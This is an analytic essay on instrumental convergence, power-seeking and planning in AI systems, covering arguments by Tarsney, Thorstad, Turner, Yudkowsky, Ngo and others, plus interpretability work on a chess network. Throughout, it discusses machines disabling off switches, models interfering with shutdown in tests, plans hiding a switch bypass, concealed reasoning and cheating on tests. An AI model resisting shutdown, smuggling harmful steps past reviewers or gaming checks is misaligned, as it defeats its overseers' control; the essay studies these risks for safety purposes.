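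Readers of a draft of Gallow's paper disputed its conclusions. Gallow replied that his theory of rational choice was standard, so critics should question how he had spread probability over desires, and he asked which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from unknown goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds by deriving an incentive without any distribution over goals, but it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its strength isn't enough to predict behaviour.

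Other philosophers question the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with one of Gallow's three biases. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and finds fault with two existing accounts.

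### When power predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis. Its agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are random in the weak sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no utility function is ruled out, and no agent is indifferent to everything. In the paper, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

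Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the position extends the range of options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as an advantage of this kind, because a surviving agent can still act, or it can do nothing and bring about much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

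Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the power each option gives may not help predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

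| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which ability a random agent will probably choose. Tarsney uses this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of all such agents.

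The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when they could gain near-total control. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do very well by almost any utility function, so most agents would be tempted to seek such control unless doing so had serious downsides or they already expected to do well without it. In a world where many agents hold one another in check, seeking power is riskier and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet life, so the thesis may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do.

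Tarsney needs a weaker assumption about goals than Gallow does, but he doesn't claim that training satisfies it. He says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random, and that such systems might have values that make them avoid power.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, who doubted the value of neutral agents, makes a broader case against the theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

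- Goal realisation: power and similar means would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and that an agent could have power as they define it and use it to save whales.

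The distinction is sound, and the theorems do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. But a machine that avoids shutdown is a serious problem even if its aims are as modest as the tank machine's.

Thorstad also doubts that counting states is a reliable guide. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With nine separate dream states, the tank example would have 12 end states. A random ranking would put one of the nine first 3/4 of the time, so the same reasoning would then imply that most machines accept shutdown. If a sensible machine would treat the nine states as one, the number of states was a poor basis for the original prediction too.

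A defender could reply that we should count only differences that matter to a realistic goal. The nine dream states all leave the tank equally empty, so the tank machine would have no reason to enter Dreamland. This is a good reply, but it makes the prediction depend on the machine's goal instead of the number of states.

Thorstad's objection to permuting goals seems the strongest of the three. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more criminal permutations without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, the number of permutations that favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one of them.

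Krakovna and Kramar's theorem only partly answers this. It excludes goals that would have led to different behaviour in training, but lets values vary freely in all other situations. By that standard, someone who had learned not to rob old ladies in one town might have any attitude to robbing them in the next.

Thorstad expects capable systems to learn better than this. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. The model could identify the right answer, which is some evidence against crude misunderstandings of a goal, but weak evidence about what a model would do if being shut down would prevent it from finishing a task.

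More direct tests suggest the opposite. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes research from this year in which some frontier models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that the experimental case for catastrophic difficulty with shutdown needs much more evidence. He is right that showing catastrophe would take more, since interference during a task is at most evidence that a model pursues goals.

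Finishing a task is also not a random goal, since developers train models to do it. Nor is the tank machine's goal, since its designers chose the cost function that leads it to disable the switch. So a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if Gallow and Thorstad are right that we can conclude little from random goals. Whether it does depends on how much weight its training has given to finishing the task compared with letting people stop it.

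## Whether the danger lies in the plans or in how they are chosen

Another argument is based on counting plans, rather than goals as in Turner's theorems. According to this argument, most plans that achieve something very hard would do great harm if anyone carried them out, so a machine could be dangerous even if it never acted.

Suppose the tank machine can't control the pump or reach the off switch. It still predicts results and picks the plan with the lowest average cost, but it only prints that plan, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The costs haven't changed, so it prints plan C, which is to disable the switch and then run the pump. The operator can read this and refuse. But if the plan comes as 400 wiring instructions and the 212th bypasses the switch, the operator could follow them all and disable the switch without realising it.

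### Yudkowsky on a planner that never acts

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated such planners in two online conversations in September 2021. Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any person could, but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose them. He argued that if it selects plans that people will approve, it is searching for whatever leads to approval. If it selects plans that work, it is searching for ways to steer the world to a result, and the people who carry out the plan are part of how that result is produced. For a system that designs molecular machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between the system sending its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person retyping them into an email.

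Yudkowsky also imagined a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind, but it may produce instructions for killing its builders if those would lead to more paperclips. He concluded that a search is dangerous because it is strong and effective, whatever its details.

Some plans are safe because finding them takes no work, such as Yudkowsky's example of a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But people would want an AI system to find plans they couldn't have found themselves, and to do that, the system has to predict the consequences of many possible actions in a complicated world.

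Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical problems. It would take a goal and a description of a situation, real or not, and return a plan. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce a planner restricted in exactly this way. He also thought that a plan that would harm its readers in the hypothetical case might harm its real readers too. And anyone could get a plan for the real world by describing the real world to the planner.

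Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, pointed out that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that one extra line of code would remove it. That claim is weaker than saying the two systems are equally dangerous, because until somebody adds the line, every plan needs a reader's approval.

### Ngo on understanding without ambition

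Ngo thinks the ability to understand the world may be separable from the ability to pursue outcomes in it. People have both, perhaps because their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and compete with one another for power. Genes also pass on very little knowledge, so each generation has to learn almost everything again, which favoured flexible learners. A network that learns mathematics or science from data faces much less of this pressure. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but soon strayed from the task.

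He expected AI systems to become much better than people at understanding the world, and at research, before they became much better at seizing power. This could happen if the training tasks were short. A system that had learned to run experiments over hours or days might be excellent at finding patterns in the data, yet lose track of its work within a month because it had never needed a long memory.

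Yudkowsky replied that such abilities have more in common than they appear to. A system that has learned to drive only red cars can also drive blue ones. On memory, he noted that the language model Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000.

Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, since someone who doesn't know how two abilities work will tend to treat them as one. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any creature that sees can also hear, so neither could settle the matter by pointing to the other's ignorance.

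Ngo also asked whether training could make a planner spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that even 1% would be lethal in a system that designs molecular machines. In his view, the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill its operators. That is a fair objection to the 1% figure, but not to Ngo's broader idea that training affects which plans a system looks for. However, Ngo's separation depends on training that doesn't reward the long-term pursuit of goals, and developers now train models to complete long tasks.

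### A random plan that works

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI put the argument about plans as a thought experiment. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, with each plan's probability depending on its length. We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

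He argues that a project this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People depend on some of those resources, such as food, water and air, and could be a threat because they could build a rival AI system. He grants that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not.

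Bensinger suggests that this seems strange because nearly all the impressive plans we know of came from people, who have similar values and ways of thinking. He expects current machine learning to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones. Training a system to imitate people wouldn't necessarily help, since it can model people without resembling them, just as it can with clouds.

Raymond Arnold explores the same idea in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment. They imagine asking an honest AI oracle, which only answers questions, how to cure cancer. Wentworth argues that most plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve acquiring resources. He adds that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan compatible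 with them has to meet many more conditions.

Arnold considers a researcher who intends to read the oracle's plans and reject the bad ones. The researcher might not recognise a bad plan, and might have to read an enormous number before finding a good one. A commenter doubted that rarity was such an obstacle, because finding a one-in-100 plan takes about 7 bits of selection and finding a one-in-10-billion plan takes about 33, which didn't look to them like a difference in kind. Another reader replied that selection takes a lot of time when people do it. If one plan in 100 million is good and checking a plan takes 10 hours, finding a good one takes about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

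The first commenter answered that people can do better than random checking by comparing two plans and moving towards the better one. Developers already train models on comparisons like these. But the method relies on people recognising the better plan, and a long search guided by their judgements will tend to find plans they overrate.

A long research plan can't specify every step in advance, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. If each of 20 experiments could have any of 10 results, a plan covering every case would have 10²⁰ branches. A plan short enough to print would have to leave many decisions to whoever or whatever carries it out. If it leaves them to a new AI system, the operator who approves the plan is approving an agent.

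### Hard tasks and the systems that do them

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Gillen (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI systems themselves. They define a hard task as one with a huge number of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed. People can specify the task only by its outcome, and it involves many unfamiliar kinds of obstacle. A system can't store a response to every obstacle in advance, so to succeed reliably it has to work out responses as obstacles arise. A response is good if it still leads to the outcome.

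They call such a system approximately consequentialist, and give a definition of a consequentialist goal:

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε.

Here *a* is the system's early actions, *s* is the later state of the world, *g* is whether the system achieved its goal, and ε is a small number. MI stands for mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reveals about another. The formula means that once an observer knows the later state of the world, learning what the system did reveals almost nothing more about whether it met its goal. "The tank is full at noon" is a goal of this kind, because an observer can check it from the water level at noon alone. "Never touch the off switch" is not a goal of this kind, because an observer must know what the system did to check it, and the water level doesn't help.

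Barnett and Gillen accept that a capable system can pursue outcomes while respecting constraints on how it achieves them. But they expect simple constraints to fail under pressure. For example, a system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They think disaster is likely because current training methods would give a system the wrong goals or leave out some of the constraints its developers intended.

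### Turner's reply

In January 2026, Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, argued against the claim that the danger lies in the possible plans themselves, whatever the AI system is like. He wasn't arguing that advanced AI will be safe.

Turner first separates Bensinger's claim, which is about most of the plans that would achieve a single hard goal, from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals would lead an AI system to do. Turner calls Bensinger's claim success-conditioned convergence because it considers only plans that succeed.

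He argues that both depend on what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and method of search. For instrumental convergence, he relies on his theorem about retargetable choosing rules, which doesn't cover a machine that accepts shutdown whatever its goal.

On success-conditioned convergence, Turner argues that nobody can say what "most" plans are like without first deciding how probable each plan is. Bensinger makes the probability depend on the plan's length. Turner replies that this already assumes something about how AI systems come up with plans. A system with an aversion to lying would settle on different plans from one that hated people, even if both achieved the same goal.

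The choice of weights can greatly change how likely a dangerous plan is. If every extra bit of length halves a plan's probability, a safe plan that is 20 bits longer than a dangerous one is about a million times less likely. "Build a powerful AI system and tell it to cure cancer" is short, while a plan that lists each step of a safe cure might be extremely long. A commenter on Arnold's post similarly argued that it would be more accurate to say that most *simple* plans for curing cancer rely on a powerful agent.

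Turner agrees that the world limits what any planner can do. He imagines being in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He can't eat both, however he reasons, but the hallway doesn't determine which door he takes.

The world also determines how much success a system must give up to be safe. Turner measures this "alignment tax" as the difference in the probability of success between a system that cares only about success and one that considers only safe plans. If a task has no safe solution, as with torturing everyone forever, the danger lies in the task. If safe plans are as easy to find as unsafe ones and work as well, the danger comes entirely from the system that chooses the plan. For most tasks, which lie between these extremes, the system's design determines whether it gives up some success to stay safe.

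The tank machine faces a tax too, measured in litres of shortfall. Choosing plan B over plan C adds 1 litre on average, and if the reserve is empty, choosing plan A over plan C adds 9. The machine's circumstances determine these amounts, but its choosing rule determines whether it accepts them. A machine that only minimises the shortfall won't accept even 1 extra litre, while one with a large enough penalty for disabling the switch will accept all 9.

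The next table uses invented figures to show how the number of safe plans and the method of choosing together affect the chance that the chosen plan is dangerous. It covers only plans that would achieve some hard goal.

| Share of working plans that are safe | All working plans equally likely | Each dangerous plan 1,000 times less likely than each safe one | Equally likely, but a reader rejects 99% of dangerous plans |
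|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The first two rows support Turner, since a system that tends to avoid dangerous plans usually picks a safe one even when 99% of working plans are dangerous. The last two rows illustrate Bensinger and Wentworth's worry that if safe plans are rare enough, neither that tendency nor a reader who catches 99 out of 100 dangerous plans makes much difference.

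Turner does not rule out a weaker conjecture, that training a system hard for success will by default produce one that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. Barnett and Gillen defend a similar conjecture. Their argument about obstacles is about what successful training produces, so it supplies the kind of premise that Turner says Bensinger's thought experiment needs.

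### Replies to Turner

One reader of Turner's essay answered with an analogy about gas. Two equal containers are joined by an open sliding door, and someone wants to close it when more than 55% of the molecules are on the left. With only 10,000 molecules, the chance of such an uneven split at any given moment is less than one in a billion trillion. In principle, a device could track the molecules and open and close the door so that they passed in only one direction. But the rarity of such uneven arrangements is still a good explanation of why an ordinary person will fail.

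The reader argued that the same might be true of AI. Perhaps nearly every program that would lead to a mind-uploading device would also kill everyone, and that might explain most of what would go wrong in practice. Pointing out that there is a better way to generate programs doesn't show that developers will use it. The reader wasn't sure that AI is like the gas but thought Turner hadn't shown otherwise.

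Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of possible programs rather than the way people generate them. The reader thought either description could be fair, and by this stage they disagreed mainly about which explanation to put first. The reasoning behind the analogy is persuasive for gas because nothing steers the molecules, but developers do steer AI systems, and the dispute is over how well they do so.

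Another reader objected to the word "psychology". As Turner uses it, a hard rule that blocks every unsafe plan counts as psychology even if it has nothing to do with how the system thinks. This makes his main point hard to deny, since anything that changes which plan a system picks counts as psychology. The point alone therefore gives no reason for optimism, which would require evidence that developers can build systems that reliably choose safe plans when those plans are rare or less likely to succeed.

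### Tools and agents

The dispute over printed plans continues an older one about tools and agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for overlooking what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but doesn't make anyone follow it. He suggested that a much more capable system could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and explaining the result and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action.

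Google Maps shows that a planner can be useful without acting, but its plans are unusually easy to judge because a driver can see the whole route and knows what makes one good. The operator with 400 wiring instructions has a harder time judging the plan, as does anyone who asks for a cure that no person could have devised.

The engineer Eric Drexler offered a more developed alternative in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that very capable AI needn't be a single agent with long-term goals. Developers could instead build a growing range of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, and some helping to develop others. One system could propose plans, others could look for flaws, and people could choose among the results. This would help with the problem in the table's last column, as long as the systems looking for flaws don't all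 miss the same dangerous plans.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems built as tools will be turned into agents. A system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts on its own, so a company that insists on approval will lose business to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents are better even at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to spend on each calculation will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

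If Branwen is right, somebody will add Yudkowsky's extra line of code. Developers have already turned language models into agents, including the ones that hacked Hugging Face in July. But Branwen's argument is about what people will choose to build, and it doesn't show that a planner is dangerous while it remains a tool. Turner makes a similar point about the claim that systems which pursue success by any means will be more profitable. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition, which can change how much developers are willing to give up for safety.

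### Mathematics as a test case

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing with Ngo on mathematics. He thought a "shallow mind" might find a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about how addition and multiplication are related, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would learn a vast number of patterns from practice proofs and combine them with a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

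He thought science would be more dangerous than mathematics because a scientist has to model the real world. Designing an experiment also means planning, since the experimenter looks for a set-up whose result will distinguish between hypotheses. He thought the danger from a system that only analysed data from experiments it hadn't influenced would fall somewhere in between.

Ngo challenged the argument in Arnold's post by suggesting other tasks in place of "cure cancer", such as beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Its defenders therefore have to explain which tasks are hard enough to be dangerous, and why.

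One commenter suggested that the answer depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is difficult but isolated from the world. Another commenter thought that even chess might not stay isolated. An oracle with information about the outside world might advise a player to ask their grandmaster opponent about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting that the player knows about an affair, so that the grandmaster would try to lose gracefully.

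AI has since solved the problem on Ngo's list, the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a known result on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote in his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that he guided the early approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

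The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four machine checks, which all finished without errors. In one of them, a second program, written independently of Lean's own checker, checked almost 1.5 million statements and definitions that the results depend on.

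The human explanation is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with help from several AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. For now, people have a proof that machines can read but nobody has fully explained, much like the one Yudkowsky imagined. His own example, the abc conjecture, may also have been proved. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported in December that Alpöge and a colleague, again working with Claude, had announced a proof of it.

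The Riemann proof counts against any version of the argument in which difficulty alone makes a task dangerous. Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem beside the Manhattan Project as an example of work on the scale they have in mind. An AI system has now done mathematics at least as difficult as that proof without a catastrophe, so the two examples probably don't belong together. The Manhattan Project is the better example because its obstacles included materials, machines and people.

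However, the proof doesn't show that a narrow mathematical system is enough. Yudkowsky had imagined a system trained only on proofs, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and converses with people. Claude's breadth doesn't show that mathematical skill brings other skills with it either, since Anthropic trained it for many kinds of work. The result therefore doesn't help settle the disagreement about red and blue cars.

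It is also weak evidence about printed plans in general, because few plans are as easy to check as a proof. Reading this one at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 46 years, but people can accept it unread because Lean checks each step, and a false proof can't pass by being persuasive. No comparable program can confirm that a treatment is safe or that 400 wiring instructions leave the off switch working. A simulation could test the wiring, but only for effects that its designers had thought to include. Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show what the system did while looking for it, such as whether it used computers without permission.

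Yudkowsky saw the November result as a warning. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035. He expects the methods behind the result to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This is consistent with his view in 2021 that a system might prove theorems safely but that the same approach wouldn't make other useful work safe.

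If he is right about the methods, the danger depends largely on what the tests measure. In formal mathematics, a proof that passes the check is what people wanted, if they stated the theorem correctly. Tests of other work may be as easy to fool as the tank's level sensor.

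## Systems that act well without visible search

The tank machine disables its off switch because it predicts the results of three plans and chooses the one with the lowest average cost. Nobody writes such a step into a typical neural network. The network turns an input into an output through a fixed series of calculations, yet some networks play chess or control robots very well. Whether the argument about planners also applies to these networks depends on how they choose their actions.

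### Working out an answer or learning it in advance

In 2022 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher then at the company Conjecture, distinguished two ways to produce good answers. A direct optimiser works out its answer when the case arises. In a situation *x*, it looks for the action *a* with the lowest cost *C*(*x*, *a*). An amortised optimiser applies a mapping learned from past answers. Its developers collect situations *x*ᵢ with good answers *a*ᵢ, then adjust the numbers φ inside a network *f* to minimise the average of

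*L*(*a*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ; φ)),

where *L* measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded one. In a new situation, the network simply calculates *f*(*x*; φ). "Amortised" refers to spreading a large initial cost over many cheap uses.

In language models, best-of-*n* selection is direct optimisation, because it generates and scores *n* responses to every new request. Reinforcement learning on the same scores is amortised optimisation, because the scoring happens during training and the model then generates only one response to each request.

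A traditional chess program is a direct optimiser. It tries out moves, replies and further moves, and needs only the rules, a way to judge positions and a lot of computing power. A network trained on chess games can choose a move immediately, but may need to learn from millions of games.

DeepMind's AlphaZero combined search with a trained network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on the same plan. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability. Its value output estimates the result of the game from a given position, so the search can stop there instead of playing on to the end. The search visits a move more often if the policy output gives it a high probability or if the value output rates the positions it leads to highly. The engine then plays the move with the most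 visits.

The search then provides training data for the network. Suppose it makes 800 visits, with 600 to a rook move, 160 to a knight move and 40 to the rest. Training pushes the network's probabilities for these moves towards 75%, 20% and 5%. The network learns to give roughly the same answer without searching, and the next search starts from this better guess.

### Whether a learned mapping is safer

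Millidge thinks direct and amortised optimisers need different safety measures. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised optimiser tends to stay near the behaviour in its training data. If that data contains little dangerous behaviour, more computing power should help the network match the data more closely, and the main risk is that the network generalises wrongly. Developers can influence such a system through its data as well as its objective.

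In the tank example, suppose engineers record 1,000 jobs in which the planner chose plan C, and train a network to imitate it. The network learns to disable the switch and run the pump without predicting or scoring outcomes. If the engineers then lock the switch in a steel cabinet, the planner may discover plan D and hide the pump. The network has never seen plan D, so it is more likely to fail clumsily.

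But the network was unsafe before anyone locked the switch. It had learned the harmful action of disabling the switch from a planner that found it by search. The network may keep doing this even when nobody is likely to interrupt, whereas the planner would choose plan A in that case. One reader of Millidge's essay made the related objection that if developers use their computing power to generate ever more varied training data, the data may include the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser would find. Removing those solutions could be as hard as keeping the planner away from them.

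Another objection is that nobody can list every situation a system will meet. Developers can measure how quickly errors fall on familiar data, but they can't predict from this how a network will behave on unfamiliar data. The CoinRun agent learned its training levels well, but in unfamiliar ones it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Language models can now also write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them propose a step, notice a problem and try another. The Kempner Institute's *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* describes models trained to do this on Sudoku and a number game called CountDown. The models explored different solutions in writing and turned back at dead ends. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models to Leela's engine, with the language model guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Training on the successful chains then builds the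 results of the search back into the model.

Millidge anticipated much of this. He described written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation, and expected advanced AI to combine the two kinds, as people do when they act on habit in familiar situations and plan in new ones. His distinction is still useful, but it applies better to the parts of a system than to the whole. For example, a reasoning model may use a learned mapping to produce each word, yet carry out a search by writing a thousand of them.

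### What a reward does to a network

Reinforcement learning might seem to settle what a network is after, since developers often describe it as training an agent to maximise reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this confuses what the training procedure does with what the trained system wants. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which change a network's policy directly. In the simplest of them, the update is

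θ ← θ + α*R* ∇log π(*a* | *s*).

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α for the step size, *R* for the reward, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of the action *a* the network took in situation *s*. ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely next time.

A network might choose between two valves by keeping a score for each and opening each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Both probabilities start at 50%. The network opens the left valve and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.4, the left valve's score rises by 0.2 and the right valve's falls by 0.2, so the left valve's probability rises to about 60%. The reward has changed the network's behaviour, but the network need not contain a representation of reward.

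Turner's main example is a robot that tidies up rubbish. A person presses a reward button each time the robot puts something in the bin, which strengthens whatever calculations led it to do so. Later the robot learns how the button works. If the robot pressed the button, this would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone.

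Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. This is a response to the common objection that training selects for systems that get a high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

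Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A model that cheats on a programming test by returning the expected answers doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because it may be trying only to pass the test, not to get the reward that its trainers compute afterwards.

He has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he expected a system to acquire other aims before it had any concept of reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

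Others think Turner's claim covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments, cites Gwern Branwen's argument that many reinforcement learning algorithms produce systems that aim at reward. Millidge pointed out that programs like AlphaZero contain a search that directly maximises expected reward, and he thinks most of the danger lies in such systems. Turner replied that AlphaZero is still extremely good without its search. He would call such a system reward-driven only if most of its optimisation came from the search rather than the network's learned judgements.

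Turner seems right that the training method alone doesn't determine what a system seeks, but training can still teach a network to disable the switch in the tank example. Suppose the network's reward is minus the number of litres short. Running the pump earns −10 on average, and disabling the switch first earns −1. If the network ever tries disabling the switch, training will tend to make it do so more often, even if it never comes to seek reward.

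### How training could produce a search

A network trained to give immediate answers might still learn to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally. They call a network that learns to do this a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective.

Gradient descent adjusts a network to reduce its errors. If a task has too many situations to memorise, a network that works out the consequences of possible actions may make fewer errors than one that only stores responses. Many small adjustments could therefore build up a search that nobody programmed. Because training scores only the network's outputs, the search could have the wrong objective. For example, if the goal is the only red object during training, a network that searches for red objects earns the same reward as one that searches for the goal.

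Millidge thought the design of most networks makes a powerful internal search difficult, because they perform a fixed number of steps and cannot branch and loop as a tree search does. A reader replied that nobody knows what design an internal search needs. A search could also extend over many passes through a network. A language model reads its own earlier words before it writes the next one, so it can store intermediate results in the text, and might conceal them there.

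*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to its output). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

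### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning inside Leela's network with the external search turned off. The network has 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It is rated over 2600 on the website Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass.

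The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that had a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

The researchers tested whether the network used information about the third move by making a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered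 square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

One part of the network often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million that control how information passes between squares, was enough in more than 10% of the puzzles to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

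This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but it provides little evidence about ordinary ones because of how the puzzles were chosen. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

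The network can look ahead and still not act on what it finds. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move each layer of the same network would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Information about the later moves was still present and influenced the output. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quieter one.

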